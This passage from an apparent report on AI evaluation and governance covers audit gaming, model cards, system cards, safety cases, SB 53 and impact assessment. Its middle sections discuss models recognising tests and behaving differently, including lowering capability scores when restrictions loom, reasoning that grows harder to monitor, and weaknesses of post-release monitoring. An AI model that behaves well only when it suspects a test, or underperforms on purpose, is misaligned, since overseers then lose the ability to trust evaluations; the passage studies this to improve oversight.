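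These methods partly answer Littlewood and Strigini by showing that a tester can learn about failures much rarer than the rule of three would allow, if she assumes something about how risk is distributed among requests. Littlewood and Strigini said an observer would need a prior belief of this kind, and this one now has some evidence behind it. The assumption is most plausible for failures that differ only in degree from those in the test set. If a new form of attack or an unfamiliar task causes a failure, the tests may have produced no near misses to extrapolate from.

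### When a company can spot the auditor

Besides missing a failure by chance, a test can mislead because the tested party knows about it and behaves differently. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would never have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them.

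An online platform can do something similar if it can tell an auditor's queries from those of its users. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) describe a platform that gives the auditor fair-looking answers and its users the usual ones. They point out that auditors generally have to announce an audit in advance. They also note that a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which researchers ran with Meta, was criticised because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study.

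A vendor can pass a test this way by changing only a few answers. The earlier hiring program selected 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from the other, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the vendor changes six of the second group's rejections to acceptances in its answers to the auditor, but leaves the decisions for real applicants unchanged, the ratio the auditor calculates rises to 48 / 60, or 0.80, and the program passes the four-fifths rule.

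An auditor might try to catch this by checking whether the answers look plausible for the task. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proved that this check fails if the platform knows what the auditor expects, because it can then choose answers that are fair and plausible. They recommend that auditors collect their own examples, with known correct answers, and keep them private. A similar problem arises in AI testing, where public test questions can end up in a model's training data.

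*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) shows that an auditor who sees only the answers a platform chooses to provide cannot detect a well-made deception, however many queries she sends. She needs a second source that the platform doesn't control, such as the decisions that ordinary users see, though this source can be imperfect. In an experiment on census data, the auditor's method of matching the two sources was right 94.2% of the time, so 127 comparisons with an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches by accident, and a much larger number would be suspicious. With those 127 comparisons, out of 750 queries in all, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

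The auditor has to work out the normal error rate herself. If she relies on the platform's figure, the platform can overstate it and pass off manipulation as ordinary error. Researchers are also trying to design audits that resist such gaming from the start, but *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), a paper on certifying safety audits against strategic platforms, has only synthetic results so far.

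### When the model can spot the test

In those cases somebody decided to deceive the tester. With a frontier model, tested and real behaviour can differ without anyone at the company intending it. The model may detect signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and answer differently.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read this reasoning and count how often the model mentions being tested, which is one of the two main ways they measure whether a model recognises a test. That count can rise during training.

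Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests probes, which are simple statistical classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to see whether they can tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one random prompt of each kind, the best probe for each of the six models studied identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar method on 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that the signal grew stronger with model size.

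A probe that separates test prompts from real ones may partly be detecting that test questions are often tidier, so it doesn't prove that the model thinks it is being tested. This is again a problem of construct validity. But some models have also said explicitly that they were being tested. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and often understood exactly what they were for.

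Developers' own reports from 2026 suggest a growing gap between how often models say they are being tested and how often they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the previous model in Anthropic's measure of *stated* awareness at release. But the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's warning that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to a summary called *Evaluation Awareness*. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of test awareness for Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

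These figures shouldn't go on one graph, because they come from different models, tests and methods. They also measure only whether models recognise a test, and a model can do that without behaving differently. Recognition undermines a test only when it changes the model's behaviour, as in the capability tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, where the prospect of restrictions lowered models' scores.

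How much damage this does depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a random 29% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Out of three million clean tests, about 2.1 million would still be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise only from 1 to 1.4 in a million. But suspicion isn't random. According to the summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, the clear cases of stated awareness came mainly from scenarios that hinted at testing and from the most extreme ones, such as telling the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it. If a model recognises every test of a particular kind of disaster, a clean record on those tests is almost no evidence about the risk of that disaster, even if the model's overall rate of awareness is low.

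Evaluators disagree about how serious the problem already is. In an open statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it was very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. But he also saw fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Both can be right, since Mallen's evidence is about the models of 2026 and Selsam was describing a trend.

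### Three replies

One reply is to make tests more realistic. Testers can remove clues that a scenario is a test, base scenarios on real work, and write new tests after training so that the model can't have learned from them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

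Realistic scenarios should work well in bias tests of general-purpose models, because job applications are ordinary and testers can copy real ones. Tests for catastrophic risk are harder to make realistic. Very few real users put a model in a position to release a pathogen or take over a data centre, so any scenario that offers the opportunity looks suspicious. Testers can study less serious misbehaviour in more believable settings, but then they have to assume that a model's behaviour there predicts its behaviour when far more is at stake.

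Developers can also monitor the model after release. This avoids the problem of making tests representative, because the sample is real use. At a billion actions a day, even a one-in-a-billion failure should turn up within days if the monitor catches it. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking how close a deployed model comes to harmful behaviour, so that the developer can act before it happens. Monitoring may be the best of the three replies for ordinary harms such as discrimination.

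Monitoring has two weaknesses when the harm is catastrophic: a developer who learns from the first failure may learn too late, and the monitor has to find very rare events without overwhelming its operators with false alarms. Suppose a billion daily actions include a thousand real failures. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would produce about a million false alarms, and operators would have to find the real failures among them. Some monitors also depend on a model's written reasoning being informative, and it may be becoming less so. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

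The remaining option is to examine the model's internal activity, which requires access that outside testers often lack. This can reveal signs of suspicion about being tested that don't appear in the model's output, as it did for Mythos Preview, so testers can discount the affected results. Researchers can also try to suppress these signs and repeat the test. If the model then behaves differently, the original result was unreliable. Unchanged behaviour is some reassurance, though the researchers may have suppressed the wrong signal.

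Of the evidence available to a tester, a model's internal activity comes closest to the second source that Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend. But their auditor could measure how often her second source was wrong, using information the platform did not influence. A researcher can check a probe of internal activity against prompts she wrote as tests and prompts from real use. That comparison relies on knowing which kind of prompt the model received, and she still has no independent record of whether the model classified it as a test.

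## Documentation: model cards, system cards and safety cases

Outsiders can weigh a test result only if they know how the testers got it: how many requests they sent, who graded the answers, and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. For most frontier models, outsiders learn this, if at all, from documents the developer publishes. Researchers designed the earliest of these documents for datasets and small, single-purpose models, and developers have since extended the format well beyond those uses.

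### Datasheets and model cards

Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data used to train and test models. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. A datasheet for the hiring program's training data might show that most past applicants were men.

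The questions in a datasheet are partly for people choosing a dataset and partly for its creators, who should read them all before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. For that reason, Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process of completing a datasheet and worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also warned that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains.

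Model cards do a similar job for trained models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results section reports performance by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and gender.

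One sample model card describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. It lists suitable uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and advises against using the program to judge emotions. The results show that when the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also notes that the test data had no labels for skin type. A developer building an app to find amusing holiday photos might accept these limitations, but one with more varied users might choose another program.

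Cards were supposed to change conduct. A buyer could compare models and avoid an unsuitable one, a developer who had to report results by group might notice a problem and fix it, and a person harmed by the model could use the card to seek a remedy. The other sample card covers a program that detects toxic comments. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. The example shows what a card can reveal, but it doesn't show that the card led to the improvement, because users had reported the problem before anyone wrote the card.

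Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of its creators. They also intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks, not to justify the release.

### What developers write down

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from October 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most popular models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Developers who reported results tended to give a single overall figure, a practice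 Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to replace.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. So cards seem to influence people, but downloads are an odd measure of success for a document that should sometimes discourage use.

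By July 2024 there were far more cards, but a smaller share of them had a section on risk. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 cards and found that 14% had such a section, compared with 17% in 2022. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the website's template blank. After the researchers removed duplicates, 2,672 cards with their own text on risk remained, or about one in 170 of those collected. The researchers suspect that many developers adapt an existing model and copy its card, in which case the copied warnings don't show that anybody tested the adapted model.

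Misuse was a particular gap. Malicious use made up only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, but 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database. The database relies on news reports, which don't cover a random sample of harms, so the true difference may be larger or smaller. The gap matters because misuse is one of the main routes to catastrophe, and developers, who are best placed to describe a model's abilities, rarely discussed who might abuse them.

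Most developers on Hugging Face are not building frontier models, and a blank card for a small translation model may do little harm. For the large companies, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It is the latest edition of a yearly score out of 100. The 13 companies averaged 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies that had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI did slightly better than the rest.

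Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index itself. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, and it included some companies for the first time. But different criteria can't explain the whole fall. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

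For catastrophic risk, the details matter more than the average. Companies usually published some results from risk evaluations, but Wan and colleagues found that these often lacked the detail anyone else would need to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data, so a reader often can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from that data.

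### Who can use the information

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of how people use them. Those who proposed the documents assumed they would inform users, help teams work together, prompt ethical reflection and encourage better practice. In practice, staff often had little time or reward for writing them, the documents fitted badly into their daily work, and people who spotted an ethical problem couldn't always act on it.

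Readers outside the companies have other complaints. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 lawyers and members of civil society organisations in 2023 for *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*. Several suspected that companies published exemplary documents for their least worrying products and nothing for the ones that most needed scrutiny. One pointed out that a company's lawyers have reason to discourage it from recording a possible harm, since the record would be evidence that the company knew about it. Others felt that the documents shifted responsibility onto users. One participant supported transparency as a political first step but said "it's not always clear what, then, gets done with that transparency".

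This group is small and mostly American, so it can't show how common these practices are. It may also be too favourable to the companies, because the researchers worked at Microsoft during the study and some of the people they approached refused to take part in industry-funded research.

### From model card to system card

The buyer of a smile detector can check its model card by trying the detector on her own photographs, but nobody can check a frontier developer's claim about biological weapons in the same way. The danger also depends on the filters, tools and monitoring around the model, which all affect what a user can do with it. Winecoff and Bogen note that components can behave differently once developers combine them, which is a good reason to document the whole system.

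Frontier developers therefore publish system cards, which cover a model together with its safeguards. These have little in common with the two-page original. Even the technical report on GPT-4, from 2023, belongs to a type that can run to more than 50 pages of dense technical language. A system card from 2026 typically adds:

- whether the model has reached a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which the company has promised stronger protection (OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical);
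- which safeguards the company uses, such as filters, account bans and protection against theft of the model, and how they held up in tests;
- what the developer found about alignment, such as whether the model deceived its testers, exceeded its instructions or recognised that it was in a test.

Much of what outsiders know about evaluation awareness in commercial models comes from these alignment findings, so they are a gain. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption is uneven and that most organisations still don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A system card also has to justify the release, which the model card left to an earlier review. It does this when the company reports that its model is below a threshold, or that its safeguards are good enough for a model above it. The evidence for that decision may be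 scattered over several chapters, and the format doesn't require the company to explain how the parts fit together.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards combine into an overall level of risk, whereas a system card accompanies the release of a particular model. Anthropic added the reports to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, in a rewrite that took effect in February 2026.

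In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work. The company argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. An outside reviewer who doubts that conclusion can challenge whichever step of the argument seems weakest, which is much harder to do with a table of scores.

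### STREAM and SB 53

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for *STREAM*, a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a developer should explain which threat a test relates to, how it was written and graded, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, how the score compares with human performance, and how the result affected the developer's conclusions.

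The laboratory trial with 153 novices would satisfy most of these demands, while a bare score on a written biology test would satisfy almost none. STREAM helps readers notice that a test is weak, but it can't make the test stronger.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires some disclosure. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and any involvement of outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, which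 outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to learn about.

The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That is far below mass death, so the law covers some disasters for which there is more relevant experience than there is for mass death.

SB 53 backs its documentation requirements with penalties, which voluntary model cards lack. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or does not follow its own framework. But the law lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could honestly report a danger that most people would find intolerable, and the law would not forbid the model's release on that ground.

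### The safety case

A safety case has to argue for that missing conclusion. Its author makes a *claim* about safety, then gives *evidence* for it and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim. A careful author also lists the conditions that would void the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. If one occurs, the author has to repair the case or withdraw it.

Engineers in several dangerous industries already write safety cases. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it before operating. The burden of proof was on the operator, who had to show that the installation was safe enough.

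*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make about an AI model: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. As models become more capable, the argument from inability stops working and developers have to rely on the others. Evaluation awareness particularly weakens the argument from good behaviour.

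### One result in two forms

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 requests for help with biological weapons, and the model refuses them all. A model card might report the result like this:

> Refusal of hazardous biology requests: 300 of 300 (100%). Tested on version 2.1 with the output filter switched on.

This is accurate and easy to compare with another model's figure. A reader will probably take it to mean that the safeguards work.

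In a safety case, the developer has to state what the result is for. The claim might be that somebody who seeks help with a biological weapon through the company's public service is very unlikely to get it. The evidence is the same 300 refusals. By the rule of three, they show with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. To get from that figure to the claim, the developer needs several premises that the card entry never mentioned:

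| Premise | What would void it |
|---|---|
| The requests resemble those of a determined attacker | Attackers use tricks or wordings that the test left out |
| The 300 tests are independent | Most of them are versions of a few original requests |
| The graders can recognise a harmful answer | A specialist finds usable details in an answer that they counted as a refusal |
| The model treats the test like real use | Its internal activity shows that it suspected a test |
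| Users get the version that the developer tested | The developer updates the model or relaxes the filter |
| Users can make only a few attempts | People whom the company bans return with new accounts |

The last premise makes a large difference. If the model fails on 1% of requests and each attempt is independent, five attempts give about a 5% chance of a harmful answer, 100 attempts give 63%, and 300 give 95%. The perfect score is therefore compatible with a system that almost any patient attacker could defeat. To support the claim, the developer also needs evidence that the company detects and stops people after a few attempts, and the refusal test provides none.

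Even then, the case covers only one route to harm. An attacker might steal a copy of the model and run it without the filter, so the developer would need a separate argument about security. A model card could list all these points as caveats but would still look complete without them, whereas a missing premise in a safety case leaves a visible gap between the evidence and the claim.

### Before training continues

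Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but a model can be dangerous while they are still training it or using it internally. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue.

A safety case for continuing a training run would be harder to write than one for a release, because the evidence would describe the latest saved version of the model, while the claim would have to cover versions that don't exist yet. A developer might argue that the current version can't break out of its test environment, but after a few more weeks of training the model could be able to. The case would have to specify which tests the developer will run during training, how often, and which results would stop the run. It would also need to show that the model can't do serious damage between tests.

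This kind of requirement suits catastrophic risk better than a model card published at release, because someone can still act on a bad answer. How much it achieves depends on who judges the safety case. A company that judges its own case has a strong incentive to approve it, since rejection would leave expensive computers idle, and the requirement then produces little more than a longer document. The company is accountable to someone else only if a regulator can reject the case and halt the run.

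### What to keep secret

An attacker could learn from a detailed report on biological tests which steps a model helps with and which requests get past its filters. Competitors could learn how the company trains its models. Mitchell and colleagues already allowed developers to leave out sensitive details and protect proprietary training methods. Leaving these out does fairly little harm in a card for a smile detector, because buyers can still test it, but the details missing from a frontier model's card may be the ones readers most need.

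Redaction solves part of the problem, because a developer can publish the number of questions, the scoring method and the result while keeping the questions secret. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

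The developer can also give the full version to a trusted party, such as a government institute, which can check that the public summary is fair. The public then has to trust the institute's competence and independence as well as the company's honesty. Companies have good reason to keep a recipe or a working attack on a filter secret, but that hardly explains why a company doesn't say how many people graded a test. IBM's score of 95 suggests that companies could disclose much more than most do, although IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than companies competing at the frontier.

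### When a persuasive case is wrong

In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and writing the safety case had become a matter of paperwork.

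A frontier developer could easily repeat this mistake. Earlier models have caused no catastrophe, and its staff want to release the new one and are looking for an argument that supports what they already believe. A structured argument may make this worse, because its neatness can give readers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

Small doubts also add up. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six premises in the example, and her doubts about them are unrelated. The chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If one fails, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, although the system may still be safe. A case with a roughly one in four chance of containing a false premise can't, on its own, support a claim that the chance of disaster is one in a million.

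The usual remedy is independent challenge. People who had no part in writing the case search for defeaters, and the developer has to answer them. They might try to get a harmful answer with their own requests, or ask biologists to regrade the refusals. Publishing their objections with the developer's replies would let readers judge whether the developer had dealt with them.

The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off on the work without reading the reports it was supposed to check.

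## Impact assessment for harms without precedent

An impact assessment is broader than a safety case, which is an argument for one claim about a system. The assessor forecasts whom the system might affect, and how, before anyone uses it. Governments have required such forecasts for roads and dams since the 1970s. Canada introduced one for automated decisions in 2019, and it shows in some detail how an assessor turns a forecast into duties.

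### How Canada scores an automated decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an assessment before they let software make, or help make, decisions that affect people's legal rights or interests. Departments fill in a questionnaire, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, to find out which of the directive's requirements apply.

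Suppose a department wants a program to sort claims for disability benefits. Its staff answer 65 questions about risk, such as why they want to automate, how the program works, what data it uses and whether they could reverse a bad decision. The answers give a raw score of up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting people or setting up a way to appeal. If the department earns at least 80% of those 77 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score.

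The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the program at one of four levels. Programs at Level II and above need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the 2024 text of the directive, the levels also had these consequences:

| Level | Score | May the program decide alone? | Who must approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | Yes | No special approval |
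| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Yes | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | No, a person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | No, a person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

If the benefits program has a raw score of 90, or 53%, it belongs at Level III, where a person has to make the final decision on each claim. With 61 mitigation points, just under the 80% mark, it stays there. With 62, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II, where that requirement no longer applies. Any scoring system has thresholds where one point changes the result, but in this one, good answers about some safeguards can remove another safeguard.

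At every level, the department must test for bias, monitor the results, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish the assessment. It must also make sure the government can test a vendor's software. At Level IV, a body outside the department can refuse permission, so that body comes close to the kind of forum Bovens described.

### What the score can miss

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points out that assessors rarely measure harm directly. For example, an environmental assessor estimates how much a factory would raise the level of a pollutant in a river, but the harm is a child falling ill. Linking the two takes a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and perhaps a psychologist who knows how exposure affects children's learning. Metcalf and colleagues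 call the measured quantity an "impact" and warn that it can become a poor measure of the harm.

Their most striking example is an assessment that followed a mass atrocity in Myanmar. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights there. Critics had accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants described the impact on the right to security as a risk that Facebook might not identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants did not mention the refugee crisis in their report and mentioned genocide only twice.

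Facebook removed accounts linked to the army, including the commander-in-chief's, partly in response to the assessment and partly under public pressure. But the consultants wrote the assessment after the violence. Facebook had commissioned it and decided what to do about it, and no outside body had the power to demand more.

Metcalf and colleagues also consider Canada's questionnaire a shallow form of accountability, because a department can answer it without explaining how its system works. They were writing about an earlier version, and a published expert review partly addresses their criticism. Participants in a later consultation by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still asked for better assessments, stronger oversight and a public register of automated systems.

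Extending the requirement to private companies is also difficult because much of the information an assessor needs is available only to a project's creators, as Selbst (2021) notes in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. This gives a company a lot of discretion, which Selbst expects it to use partly to avoid liability and protect profits. Its staff can answer every question while changing very little about the product. If the law is vague, companies may also end up defining what counts as compliance.

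Selbst still supports assessments, which are meant to make companies think about harm early and to leave a record policymakers can learn from. The record can be useful even if companies cooperate half-heartedly. That is a decent fallback for discrimination in hiring, where a regulator can use the record to write a better rule next year, but a less reassuring one when the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

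Assessments can be thin even when researchers act in good faith. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 computing researchers at companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers…* (2025) and found a culture that prized speed, disagreement about what "societal impact" means, and little practical support for assessing it. Academic researchers have struggled too. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The results were patchy, and a year later the organisers relaxed the requirement and made it part of a checklist.

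### When the answer is unknown

Canadian officials who don't know the answer to a question in an impact assessment must choose the option with the lowest score, which for a risk question is the option with the least risk. This does little damage if the gap in their knowledge is small and the department fills it when it repeats the assessment before launch. But for a harm without precedent, the rule makes officials record the risk as low because they don't know how large it is.

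The questionnaire has 20 questions about a system's impact, worth up to 52 points. If a department could answer none of them and scored zero on each, its total could not exceed 117 of 169 points, or 69%, however it answered the other questions. That is Level III, so the department would not need the Treasury Board's approval.

The form, which was not designed for frontier AI, covers decisions about individual clients, leaves out systems in test environments, and has a top level that would include both a permanent loss of someone's rights and the end of civilisation. But anyone who assesses a system in advance has the same difficulty with missing answers. Watkins, Moss and colleagues note in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that advance assessments rest on existing information, such as earlier uses of a system and its behaviour in tests. Bengio and colleagues call the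 resulting choice an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait.

The opposite rule, scoring every unknown as the worst possible answer, would be safer but not very useful, because almost any new system could then reach the top level and officials could no longer use the score to decide where to look first.

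### The American rule on improbable catastrophes

American environmental law has tried both approaches. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study a project's significant environmental effects before approving it. Under detailed rules issued in 1978 by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, an agency that could not obtain an important fact but wanted to go ahead anyway had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was.

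Courts enforced this requirement. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court considered a plan for an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. It ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have analysed what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay, even though such a spill was unlikely.

Critics objected that people can always imagine a worse case. In 1986 the Council replaced the rule with one that required agencies to say what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider effects with "catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low", but only if the analysis was based on credible evidence rather than pure conjecture.

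The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort. It also held that the statute requires agencies to inform themselves about the consequences of a decision but leaves them free to make an unwise one. An environmental assessment could therefore delay a dangerous project or embarrass its supporters, but an honest account of the danger did not legally prevent approval.

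A later dispute is closer to the misuse of AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider terrorist attacks when it assessed a spent-fuel store at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California, partly because it could not quantify the risk. In 2006 an appeals court rejected this reason because the Commission could discuss the danger without a number. Three years later, in a case about a plant in New Jersey, another appeals court decided that the link between licensing a plant and a terrorist attack was too remote for the statute to cover. A developer could make the same argument about someone who uses its model to build a weapon.

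The rule no longer applies, because in 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations under the statute and left agencies to rely on their own procedures. That year the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what to study. The 1986 wording may still be the better starting point for AI. Under it, an assessor can't treat missing evidence as a sign of safety, but doesn't have to study every imaginable disaster. Its weakness is the word "credible", because a company that can decide for itself which evidence is credible can dismiss loss of control as conjecture and leave it out.

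### Scenarios and fault trees

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) recommends including catastrophic risks in ordinary risk and impact assessments. Barrett and colleagues wrote it to supplement the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework, which had acknowledged catastrophic risks but gave little detailed advice on them. If nobody can measure the probability of a harm yet, they want the assessor at least to follow steps that an outsider can check.

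In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques, drawing on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. In scenario analysis, assessors imagine how the future might unfold and look for dangers. They might begin with a company giving a model control of its servers and ask what could follow. In the fishbone method, they start with a disaster and work backwards through its possible causes. Koessler and Schuett stress that the ten techniques are not enough for catastrophic risks from AI and that companies also need to test models for dangerous capabilities.

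A fault tree adds logic and numbers to the backward reasoning. Suppose an analyst wants the chance that a determined attacker gets instructions for a weapon from a model within a year. All the figures here are invented:

- Through the public service, the attacker must get past the filter (10%) *and* escape the company's monitoring (5%), so this route has a 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance of success.
- With a stolen copy, the attacker must steal the model (1%) *and* manage to run it (50%), which also gives 0.5%.
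- Either route is enough, so the total is about 1%.

The first line assumes that the filter and the monitoring fail independently. If both rely on the same classifier, the monitoring might miss half of the attackers who get past the filter. The public route then has a 5% chance of success, and the total rises to about 5.5%. The tree looks the same either way, so a reader would notice the difference only by asking how the safeguards work.

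Researchers had already drawn fault trees for a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Koessler and Schuett doubt that such trees can provide much insight on their own, because catastrophic risks also involve economic, political and social factors that interact. One alternative they suggest is system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how a whole system of controls can fail. To estimate probabilities, they strongly recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. This reduces the influence of the most outspoken experts. But it can't add knowledge that none of the experts has, and their estimates may converge on a wrong number.

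### What nuclear analysts learned

Probabilistic risk assessment combines trees like these into an estimate of risk for a whole installation. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study used the method to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. Reviewers later concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

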